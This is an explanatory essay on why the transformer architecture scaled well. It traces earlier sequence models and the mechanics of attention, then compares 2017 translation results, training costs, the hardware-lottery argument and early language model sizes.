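# Why the transformer architecture scaled so well

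## Earlier sequence models and how attention works

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence, by repeatedly mixing information between them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The GPT, Claude and Llama families of language models now use it, and Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) calls it the most widely used type of network for such models. Researchers also use versions of it for images, proteins and molecules.

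The transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about its data than the networks it replaced, and it kept improving as engineers gave it more parameters, data and computing power. There are several competing explanations for this. Information travels between distant inputs in a single step. The calculations run in parallel on modern chips. The weak assumptions may do little harm once data are plentiful, and the transformer trains stably at large sizes. Or it may simply have benefited from being the design that everyone already used and tuned. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of what the earlier designs assumed and what a transformer layer computes.

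### Basic terms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The context is the earlier text that the model can use for its prediction.

The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the German word "Trägheit" (inertia), which takes three tokens. In networks for other kinds of data, a token might be a small square of an image or a single atom. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and works on that. The length of this vector is the network's width.

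A parameter is one of the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training lowers the loss, a measure of prediction error. For a language model, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "all" comes next in the example above, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. A token with a probability of only 0.08 would have produced a loss of 2.53, and one with a probability of 1 would have produced a loss of zero. The average loss over a large body of text measures how well the model predicts.

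Data alone never determine what a network should learn. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, so a learning method needs some basis other than the points for choosing one. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as whatever allows a learning algorithm to prioritise one solution over another, independently of the observed data. For example, fitting a straight line by least squares assumes a line before any data are collected. In a neural network, these assumptions are often built into the wiring, meaning which inputs connect to which outputs and which connections share the same parameters. Training changes the parameters but not the wiring, so more data cannot remove these assumptions.

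### What the earlier designs assume

The simplest language model is a table of counts. To estimate how likely "blue" is after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", one could count how often that phrase occurs in a large collection of text and how often "blue" follows it. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small for this, because people keep producing sentences that nobody has written before. An n-gram model therefore looks only at the last few words, one in a bigram model and two in a trigram model. In 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a Berkeley restaurant guide, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the bigram probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33.

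The tables fill slowly even though these contexts are short. The restaurant collection has 1,446 distinct words, which allow about 2.1 million pairs and 3 billion triples. Jurafsky and Martin print the pair counts for eight words chosen because they go together, and half of the 64 cells are still zero. A more serious problem is the assumption that only the last few words matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the plural "are" depends on "keys", four words back. A trigram table records only what follows "the cabinet", which is more often followed by "is" than by "are". More text would make those counts more precise, but the context would still leave out "keys".

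Recurrent networks do away with the fixed window. They read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, a vector called the hidden state. At step t the network computes

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

where x_t is the vector of the current token, h_{t−1} is the summary so far, U and W are matrices of parameters, and g is a simple non-linear function. Since U and W are the same at every step, the network handles sequences of any length, and in principle the summary can hold information from the very first word. The design assumes that a fixed-size summary suffices, however long the text, and that the same update rule is right at every step.

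Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, which causes two practical problems. The first arises in training, which adjusts the parameters using the gradient, a measure of how the loss changes with each parameter. The gradient has to pass back through every step between a word and the earlier word it depends on, and over many steps it tends to shrink towards zero. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the best-known recurrent network, eases this problem by carrying a second vector and using learned gates to control what enters and leaves it. The LSTM does not solve the second problem, which is that step t cannot begin until step t−1 has finished.

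Convolutional networks come from image processing. A convolutional layer slides one small filter, say three pixels by three, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. This design assumes that neighbours matter most and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Battaglia and colleagues explain that both assumptions suit photographs because nearby pixels vary together, this correlation weakens with distance, and the statistics are much the same all over an image. A three-by-three filter needs nine weights, whereas a layer that connects each of the 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 grey image to each of 1,024 outputs needs about a million.

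### What an assumption buys and what it costs

A fully connected layer can compute any function that a convolutional layer can, but *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that training is very unlikely to find the convolutional solution unless the wiring enforces it. This is because a fully connected layer learns separate weights for each position, so learning to detect a cat's ear in the top left corner doesn't help it detect ears in the bottom right. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) puts the number of extra examples needed on the order of N² for images N pixels on a side.

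Convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in an image. *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (2020) tests how strong this assumption should be, using a layer whose designers can set how far the filter may vary from place to place. The settings range from ordinary convolution, with the same filter everywhere, to a separate small filter for each location. On three image collections (handwritten digits, small photographs and faces), the intermediate setting beat both extremes. Convolution usually outperforms the layer with separate filters because typical collections are too small to determine a filter for every location. But the assumption is only roughly true, and enforcing it strictly reduces accuracy somewhat. A portrait collection, for example, tends to have the eyes in the same region of every picture.

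A correct assumption built into a network saves data, because the network need not learn it from examples. A wrong or overly strict one limits how low the loss can go, so past a certain point more data stops helping. If so, a design with weaker assumptions should do worse on small datasets and catch up, or pull ahead, on large ones. Battaglia and colleagues attributed deep learning's preference for minimal assumptions to cheap data and computing, which make it rational to give up some data efficiency for flexibility. They still argued for building entities and relations into networks to help them generalise beyond the training data. One of the co-authors was Ashish Vaswani, the first author of the transformer paper.

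### Attention as an addition to a recurrent translator

Translation gave researchers reason to doubt that a fixed-size summary was enough. In the neural translation models of 2014, an encoder, usually recurrent, compressed the source sentence into one vector, and a decoder generated the translation from that vector. The vector was the same size for a fifty-word sentence as for a five-word one, and earlier work had found that translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the single vector was the bottleneck and removed it.

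Their encoder kept one vector h_j for each source word, and the decoder received a fresh mixture of these vectors for every word it produced. For output word i, a small network a scored each source position j against the decoder's current state s_{i−1}:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The result c_i is a weighted average of the source vectors, with weights that depend on their content. Because a weighted average changes smoothly with its weights, the gradient passes through it, and the scoring network learns along with the rest of the system. Nobody has to specify which French word corresponds to which English one. In translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne",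 the trained system put its weight for "zone" on "Area", two words ahead, and then moved back one word at a time.

Bahdanau and colleagues compared English-to-French translation models with and without attention, using 348 million words of training text, a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language and about five days of training per model. They scored translations of 3,003 test sentences with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human translation. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the plain model scored 17.82 and the attention model 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the plain model trained on longer ones. The plain model's score dropped steeply as test sentences got longer, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed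 no decline even on test sentences of 50 words or more. Moses, a conventional system built from tables of phrases, scored 33.30 on the full test set, compared with 28.45 for an attention model trained for much longer. On sentences without unknown words, that attention model scored 36.15 and Moses 35.63.

Some of the gain may come from the attention model's encoder, which had two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, while the plain model's encoder had only one. That difference would not easily explain why the gap between the models widened with sentence length, which the bottleneck theory predicts.

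In this system attention only assisted a recurrent network. Both encoder and decoder still worked through their sentences one step at a time.

### Inside a transformer layer

Vaswani and colleagues kept attention but dropped recurrence. Their translation model still had an encoder and a decoder, with six layers each. Today's language models generally use only the decoder, a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers with the same design but separate parameters.

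In Jurafsky and Martin's example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" could refer to the chicken if the sentence continues with "was too tired", or to the road if it continues with "was too wide". The network first gets a vector for "it" from a lookup table, which gives the same vector in every sentence. The attention layer then has to bring in information from both "chicken" and "road", since either could matter to what follows.

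The layer multiplies each token's vector x by three parameter matrices, W^Q, W^K and W^V, to produce three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. A token's query is used to gather information from earlier tokens. Its key is compared with the queries of later tokens, and its value is the information it contributes to them. Bahdanau's system used the same vector h_j as both key and value. The score for a token i and an earlier token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dot products replaced Bahdanau's small scoring network because many of them can be computed as a single matrix multiplication, which chips do very fast.

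The layer divides each score by the square root of d_k, the length of the query and key vectors. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so with the 64 entries of the original model a typical score is around 8 in size. Softmax applied to numbers that large puts nearly all the weight on one token and leaves a gradient close to zero, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products did poorly at larger sizes. After the division the layer applies softmax and takes the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

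$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For example, suppose a token has scaled scores of 2, 0 and 1 with three earlier tokens (a real layer would also include the token's score with itself). The exponentials are e² = 7.39, e⁰ = 1 and e¹ = 2.72, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.91, 0.33).

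Without the scaling, and with d_k at 64, the same scores would have been 16, 0 and 8, and the first token would have received 99.97 per cent of the weight. Training could then barely change that weight, because its rate of change with respect to its own score would fall from about 0.22 to about 0.0003. With scaling, if the third token were replaced by a word with a scaled score of 3, the weights would become 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71. A convolutional filter would apply the same weight to that position whatever word was there.

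If "it" needs one kind of information from "chicken" and another from "because", a single weighted average blurs the two, an effect that Vaswani and colleagues describe as reduced effective resolution. They therefore run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own W^Q, W^K and W^V. The original model had eight heads, each using vectors of 64 numbers instead of the full 512, so the total computation was about the same as for one full-width head. Another matrix combines the eight results into one vector of the original width.

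A language model that predicts the next token must not use that token as input. The attention layer therefore has a mask that sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e^−∞ is zero, those positions get no weight. The vector at each position then depends only on the tokens up to that point, so during training one pass over a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 valid predictions, each with its own loss.

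After attention comes the feed-forward part, a small network that multiplies by a matrix, sets all negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate vector is usually larger than the input, with 2,048 numbers in the original transformer against a width of 512. The layer applies the same network to every position separately, so no information passes between tokens here. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's parameters, including recipes for both attention and feed-forward layers. Attention routes data from one position to another, and the feed-forward layers do arithmetic on what has arrived.

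Two further elements, residual connections and layer normalisation, keep deep stacks trainable. A residual connection adds the output of each part of a layer to that part's input, so a token's vector travels up the stack as a running sum and the gradient has a direct path back down. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a range that suits training, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition, whereas the version that Jurafsky and Martin present normalises the input to each part and leaves the running sum unnormalised.

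The order of the words is still missing. As Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Attention and Transformers*, lecture slides from Stanford, put it, attention "operates on sets of vectors", and a set has no order. Without a mask or some other signal, an attention layer would give "dog" the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The 2017 design adds a position encoding to each token's vector at the bottom of the stack, a pattern of sine and cosine waves of different lengths that is unique to each position:

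$$PE_{(pos,2i)} = \sin(pos/10000^{2i/d}), \qquad PE_{(pos,2i+1)} = \cos(pos/10000^{2i/d})$$

Here pos is the position, d is the width of the vector, and i counts through pairs of its entries. For any fixed offset k, the encoding of position pos + k is the same linear function of the encoding of pos, whatever pos is. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would make it easy for the model to learn relations such as "the word before this one".

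After the last layer, a final matrix turns each position's vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode for a transformer in about 50 lines, compared with thousands of lines in real software.

### One set of matrices for every length and every pair

The sizes of the layer's learned matrices do not depend on the length of the text. W^Q turns a token's vector into a query in the same way whether the token is the third of ten or the nine-hundredth of a thousand. The table of attention weights does grow with length, from 100 entries for ten tokens to a million for a thousand, but the layer computes it afresh for each text instead of storing it as parameters. The same W^Q and W^K therefore relate token 2 to token 5 and token 40 to token 900, so anything learned from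 one pair applies to all the others.

A fully connected layer over a text of 1,024 tokens with width 768 would have 786,432 inputs and as many outputs, so it would need about 618 billion weights and would work only at that length. The matrices of an attention layer of the same width contain 2.4 million weights. The transformer makes stronger assumptions than the fully connected network, even though people call it a general-purpose design, but nobody could gather the data to train the fully connected network.

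The size of a transformer follows from counting the matrices. *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) works it out for a layer of width d whose feed-forward part has an intermediate size of 4d. The attention has 4d² + 4d parameters, for the query, key, value and output matrices with their offsets. The feed-forward part has 8d² + 5d, and the two normalisations have 4d, which makes 12d² + 13d in all. For any realistic width the second term hardly counts, and the usual approximation is

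$$N \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$$

Twelve layers of width 768 have 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million, parameters. Two thirds of these are in the feed-forward parts. The token lookup table adds another 28 million with the 37,000-token vocabulary of the 2017 English–German model. Doubling the number of layers doubles the layers' parameters, and doubling the width quadruples them, so an engineer can make the model bigger by changing only a couple of numbers. Context length does not affect the number of parameters in the layers.

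### Steps in sequence and paths between positions

Vaswani and colleagues justified the design partly by comparing two quantities for each kind of layer. The first is the number of operations that must run one after another, which limits how much parallel hardware can help. The second is the number of steps a signal needs to travel between the two most distant positions, since long paths make dependencies harder to learn. In their table, n is the sequence length and k is the width of a convolutional filter. The last column below gives the path length for 1,000 tokens and a filter of width 3.

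| Layer type | Operations that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions | Path for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | constant | 1 step |
| Recurrence | grows with n | grows with n | about 1,000 steps |
| Convolution | constant | grows with log_k(n) | about 7 layers |

The convolution row describes the favourable case, in which each higher layer applies its filters to inputs spaced further apart. With ordinary filters over adjacent positions, the path grows with n/k, and connecting the ends of a 1,000-token text takes hundreds of layers. Limiting attention to a neighbourhood of r tokens also lengthens its path, to n/r.

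The first column relates to the parallel-training explanation. A graphics chip does thousands of multiplications at once, but a recurrent network must finish step 999 before starting step 1,000, however large the chip. A transformer does not have this limit when it trains on existing text or processes a prompt. It loses the advantage when it generates text, because it also produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the context for the next.

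The path lengths in the table support the explanation from direct connections in theory, but they don't show that training will learn to use the short paths. Attention's averaging may also blur the information that passes through these connections, which the multiple heads are meant to offset. Full attention scores every pair of tokens, so for a text of n tokens and a network of width d, its computation per layer grows with n² × d, against n × d² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore takes less computation when the text is shorter than the network is wide, as sentences in translation mostly were in 2017, but more when the context is very long.

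### What the transformer still assumes

The transformer has few built-in priors, meaning assumptions made before seeing the data. People sometimes say it has none, but it has at least four. It lacks the recurrent network's fixed-size summary and the convolutional network's preference for neighbours. Battaglia and colleagues classify it as a network on a graph where every word connects to every other, so the model learns from the data which connections matter.

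- Someone divides the input into tokens before training begins. The network receives one vector for a whole word or word-piece and has no direct access to the letters inside it, and in an image it has none to the arrangement of pixels within a patch except through that patch's vector.
- Someone chooses how to encode position. The choice turned out to matter little in the 2017 experiments, where a learned table of positions gave nearly identical results to the sine waves. Vaswani and colleagues kept the waves because they might carry over to sequences longer than those in training, whereas a learned table has no entry for a position it has never covered.
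- All positions share the same weights. This is probably the strongest of the four, and recurrent and convolutional networks make it too. Battaglia and colleagues show its value with a network that must predict something about a set of planets. A fully connected network may have to treat each ordering of the same planets as a new problem, and ten planets have 3.6 million orderings. A network that applies one function to every pair of planets and adds up the results faces a single problem.
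- Tokens exchange information by weighted average. Battaglia and colleagues list sums, means and maxima among the ways to combine signals from many sources, and each makes some things easy and others hard. Since the weights of a head always sum to one, a head that spreads its weight evenly over identical tokens returns the same vector for three of them as for five. It reports proportions readily. Recovering the count takes further information, for instance from the position encoding, and more work in later parts of the network.

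## Machine translation in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on machine translation, the task attention had been developed for. They used 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French pairs. Both datasets were public and came from the 2014 edition of WMT, an annual translation workshop with a shared test set. They trained two sizes of model on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics chips (GPUs). The base model had 65 million parameters and trained for 12 hours. The big model was twice as wide, had 213 million parameters and trained for 3.5 days.

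### How BLEU scores a translation

The measure was again BLEU. It rests on the share of a system's word sequences that also occur in the human version. The sequences are typically up to four words long, according to *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, a reference page on such scores. Suppose the human wrote "the committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the system wrote "plan" instead of "budget". Then 7 of its 8 single words match, 5 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 2 of its 5 sequences of four. With these shares as p₁ to p₄,

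$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min(1, e^{1-r/c}) \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where c is the length of the system's output and r that of the human version. The length term stops a system from scoring well by writing only the few words it is sure of. Here the lengths are equal and the score is 59. In practice the counts run over the whole test set, since a single sentence often has no matching sequence of four words at all.

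BLEU penalizes a good synonym as much as a blunder, so a lead of less than a point may mean nothing to a reader. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, tuned a translator directly for a metric closely related to BLEU. Its English–French BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average score from human raters, who judged 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 4.46 to 4.44.

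### The rivals and the results

Google's translator, GNMT, was the strongest well-known recurrent system. It had eight LSTM layers in the encoder, eight in the decoder, and attention between the two. Training it on English–French data took 96 GPUs about six days.

Two other rivals had already replaced recurrence with convolution. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) describes ByteNet, which works on single characters and has no attention. Its spaced-out filters keep the paths between distant characters short. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) describes ConvS2S, which has 15 layers each in the encoder and decoder, and attention from every decoder layer to the source sentence. Training took 18.5 days on one GPU for German and about 37 days on eight GPUs for French. The fourth rival was a recurrent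 mixture of experts, which has many parallel sub-networks but runs only a few of them for each token.

Vaswani and colleagues took the competing systems' scores from earlier papers. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that predict each word together. The GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles each had eight models.

| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training cost, German (operations) | Training cost, French (operations) |
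|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
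| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English-to-German translation, the big transformer beat the best ensemble by two BLEU points. The base model also beat every ensemble, with about a third of the training compute of a single ConvS2S model and a seventh of GNMT's. The big model took as much compute as GNMT and more than twice as much as ConvS2S.

The French results are less clear. The base model scored lower than every rival with a French score. The big model took less than a quarter as much computation to train as any of those rivals, but its score is uncertain, because Vaswani and colleagues give 41.8 in their abstract and table and 41.0 in the text. Both figures are higher than the scores of the other single models, but only 41.8 is higher than those of all the ensembles.

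The base model probably scored low partly because its training was short. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) trained a base transformer on the French data for 90 hours on 16 GPUs and got a BLEU score of 39.43. Their big model still scored 1.3 points higher, a larger advantage than the 0.7 points it had on the smaller German dataset.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of operations used in training by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip. For the base model, this gives 43,200 seconds × 8 chips × 9.5 trillion operations per second, or 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip waiting for an earlier result counts as fully busy. The figures therefore measure chip time, adjusted for chip speed, and a design that leaves chips idle gets a high figure even if it needs little arithmetic.

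### Why the transformer trained faster

The main problem with recurrent networks was that they left chips idle. An LSTM layer must process a 50-token sentence one token at a time, whereas an attention layer computes all 2,500 pairwise scores in one matrix multiplication, the operation that GPUs and Google's TPUs do fastest. Recurrent networks can keep a chip busy by processing many sentences at once, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long sequences fit in a batch.

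This constraint affected GNMT's design as well as its speed. Wu and colleagues put each layer on a different GPU. A layer that reads left to right can start on the first word as soon as the layer below has finished that word, so all the layers run at once, slightly staggered. A layer that reads right to left has to wait for the layer below to reach the end of the sentence. Translation needs the context on both sides of each word, which reading in both directions provides, but Wu and colleagues used it only in the bottom layer of the encoder because using it in every layer would have limited them to two GPUs working in parallel. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, says that the inefficiency of training recurrent networks on Google's large internal translation data was one of the motivations for the transformer.

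Chen and colleagues measured the difference by running all the designs in the same software on P100 GPUs. Their recurrent translator needed 28.1 billion operations to process a pair of 50-token sentences, slightly fewer than the big transformer's 31.2 billion. Yet in training it processed 30 sentence pairs per second on each GPU, compared with 50 for the transformer. On these figures, the transformer did about 1.9 times as much arithmetic per second on the same chip. This is good evidence for the parallel-training explanation, and it suggests that the effect is a factor of about two for sentences.

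### The hardware lottery

A factor of two in speed might decide which design succeeds, regardless of other merits. Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications. Deep networks became practical only after researchers began to train them on GPUs, which were designed for video games and graphics. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

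According to Hooker, the effect reinforces itself. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers optimise for the networks that customers already use, which makes unusual networks relatively slower. Capsule networks, an alternative to convolution for images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs.

Hooker's essay does not discuss the transformer, but Joshi applies its argument to it. A graph neural network passes messages along the links of a given graph, such as the bonds of a molecule. In a transformer every token links to every other, so the arithmetic becomes one dense matrix multiplication. A network with few links per node has less to compute, but it must look up each node's neighbours, which GPUs do so poorly that training usually takes orders of magnitude longer. Joshi concludes that transformers are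 graph neural networks that are currently winning the hardware lottery.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Translation offers a partial test, because the convolutional models also process all positions at once. By the same calculation as above, ConvS2S did about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per second on a P100 as the recurrent translator. It still translated worse than the transformer. When Chen and colleagues retrained it, it scored 25.01 BLEU on German, against 27.26 for a base transformer with about a third as many parameters. This suggests that a good fit with the chips was not enough to match the transformer.

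ConvS2S lacked some of the transformer's training techniques, which could account for the gap. *Why Self-Attention?* (Tang, Müller and colleagues, 2018) largely removed that difference by training all the designs with the same software and techniques. On the 2014 German test, the transformer still scored 26.7 BLEU, compared with 23.9 for ConvS2S, 23.3 for a recurrent translator and 24.7 for a stronger recurrent design from a different toolkit. Convolution's narrow window does not explain the gap either. When Tang and colleagues widened ConvS2S's filters so that its decoder could use up to 48 earlier tokens instead of 16, its grammar improved but its BLEU score fell from 23.9 to 23.3.

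Parallel training alone did not produce a good translator, but convolution later caught up. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (2019) describes a kind of convolution with fixed weights that needed far fewer parameters and much less computation than the usual kind, and was competitive with the best attention models. Standard GPU routines for convolution ran it slowly. On short sequences it was faster to copy the filter's weights into a large, mostly zero matrix and do a matrix multiplication, which gave the convolution the same form as an attention layer.

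That is roughly the mechanism Hooker describes, though it doesn't show that a better design lost. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also argues that the hardware lottery changed which ideas were cheap and convenient enough to pursue, without making the transformer scientifically empty or proving its rivals superior. Designs that train efficiently attract more tools, larger implementations and more investment, and their popularity can then be mistaken for theoretical necessity.

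### How much of the gain came from attention

GNMT and ConvS2S already used attention between the decoder and the source sentence. The transformer added self-attention, in which the tokens of one sentence attend to each other. It also came with several training techniques, some of which mattered a great deal. Vaswani and colleagues' base model scored 25.8 on their German development set. It scored 24.9 with one attention head instead of eight, and 24.6 without dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's numbers to zero during training to keep it from memorising the data.

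Chen and colleagues applied techniques used in the transformer to a recurrent translator, GNMT. They added layer normalisation, multi-head attention to the source sentence and label smoothing, which trains the model to assign a little probability to tokens other than the correct one. They also switched to synchronous training, in which all the GPUs finish their share of a batch before the parameters change. The resulting model, RNMT+, had 379 million parameters, about as many as the big transformer's 375 million.

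| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | GPUs | Hours, German | Hours, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (earlier result) | 24.67 | 38.95 | – | – | – |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 40.73 | 16 | 48 | 120 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 32 | 40 | 120 |

In this comparison, the transformer scored 3.3 BLEU points higher than GNMT on German and 1.8 higher on French, but 0.55 and 0.27 points lower than RNMT+. The gaps with RNMT+ are small given what Wu and colleagues found about BLEU and human judgement, so the safest reading is a tie. Even a tie means that most of the transformer's quality advantage in 2017 did not depend on replacing recurrence.

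RNMT+ differed from GNMT in architecture as well as training. All six of its encoder layers read in both directions, which Wu and colleagues had ruled out because of the waiting it caused. Chen and colleagues accepted the slowdown and used twice as many GPUs. Multiplying GPUs by hours gives 1,280 GPU-hours for RNMT+ on German against 768 for the transformer, and 3,840 against 1,920 on French. The recurrent network could match the transformer's quality, but it needed 1.7 to 2 times as much chip time. That is a strong reason to choose the transformer for a much larger model.

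The experiment also gives some evidence against the idea that transformers are unusually easy to train. Chen and colleagues removed one technique at a time from each model. Without layer normalisation, training broke down for both. Without synchronous training, RNMT+ lost 1.3 points on French, while the transformer's training broke down. RNMT+'s scores also fluctuated less than the transformer's late in training. At this size, both models relied on these techniques for stable training, the transformer at least as much as the recurrent network.

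Self-attention did help in the encoder. Chen and colleagues found that a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 on French, slightly better than either original model, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. Adding transformer layers on top of a trained recurrent encoder, with the decoder still recurrent, raised the score to 41.67. Domhan (2018), in *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, reached a similar conclusion from separate experiments. Recurrent and convolutional models came very close to the transformer when they borrowed its other components, and self-attention mattered much more in the encoder than in the decoder, where a recurrent or convolutional network usually did just as well. Language models generally kept only the decoder, so the translation results gave little indication of how much attention would help them.

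### What attention did better

Tang and colleagues tested whether short paths help with long-range dependencies, using about 35,000 German sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. Each sentence was paired with a copy in which the verb had the wrong number, like "the plan will be approved" with a plural verb. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. When more than ten words separated subject and verb, the transformer was right 97.1 per cent of the time and the two recurrent translators 96.3 and 95.1 per cent. ConvS2S was right only 84.9 per cent of the time, although its paths are shorter than a recurrent network's. At distances of 13 words or more, the better recurrent translator matched or beat the transformer. Short paths evidently did not set the transformer apart, at least for sentences of ordinary length.

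The transformer was clearly better at choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word, such as the German "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a queue. Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer is good at extracting meaning from the source text, which would fit its strength as an encoder.

The transformer and a recurrent translator performed about equally well when retrained on only about 135,000 sentence pairs, whereas the transformer had been 3.4 BLEU points ahead with the full 5.9 million. A design with weaker built-in assumptions should gain more from extra data, as the transformer did here, but two dataset sizes are too few to establish a trend.

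## Language modelling from LSTMs to GPT-3

Translation models work on single sentences, whereas a language model may draw on a thousand or more earlier tokens. It also needs no human translations, so its training text can run to trillions of words. Both differences could help a design with short paths between tokens and weak assumptions about the text. But the famous transformer language models were also much larger than the recurrent models before them, so their success might have come from their size rather than their design.

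### How large the earlier models were

| Year | Model | Design | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sparse non-negative matrix model | count-based | 33 billion |
| 2016 | Ordinary character-level LSTMs | LSTM | 7.4 million and 29.5 million |
| 2016 | Largest LSTM | LSTM | 3.3 billion, mostly word tables |
| 2017 | Largest mixture of experts | LSTM with expert layer | 137 billion |
| 2018 | GPT-1 and BERT | transformer | hundreds of millions |
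| 2019 | GPT-2 | transformer | 1.5 billion |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | transformer | 175 billion |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | transformer | 405 billion |

The two ordinary LSTMs are baselines from *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained the much larger ones at Google on 0.8 billion words of news for *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016). They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Perplexity fell steadily with size, from 54.1 for an LSTM with 512 units to 30.0 for their best single model. The best models were the largest that fitted in a GPU's memory, and the best result took three weeks on 32 GPUs.

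Most of the parameters in these LSTMs were in word vectors outside the recurrent layers. The vocabulary had 793,471 words, and the 512-unit model stored two vectors of 512 numbers for each word, one for reading it and one for predicting it. These vectors made up 812 million of the model's 820 million parameters. The LSTM layers in this family of models held only 2 million to 151 million parameters, according to Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*.

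*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) puts the transformers GPT-1 and BERT in the hundreds of millions of parameters. GPT-2 has 48 layers of width 1,600, which gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or 1.47 billion parameters, plus 80 million for the token embedding table. The parameter count for GPT-3 comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022).

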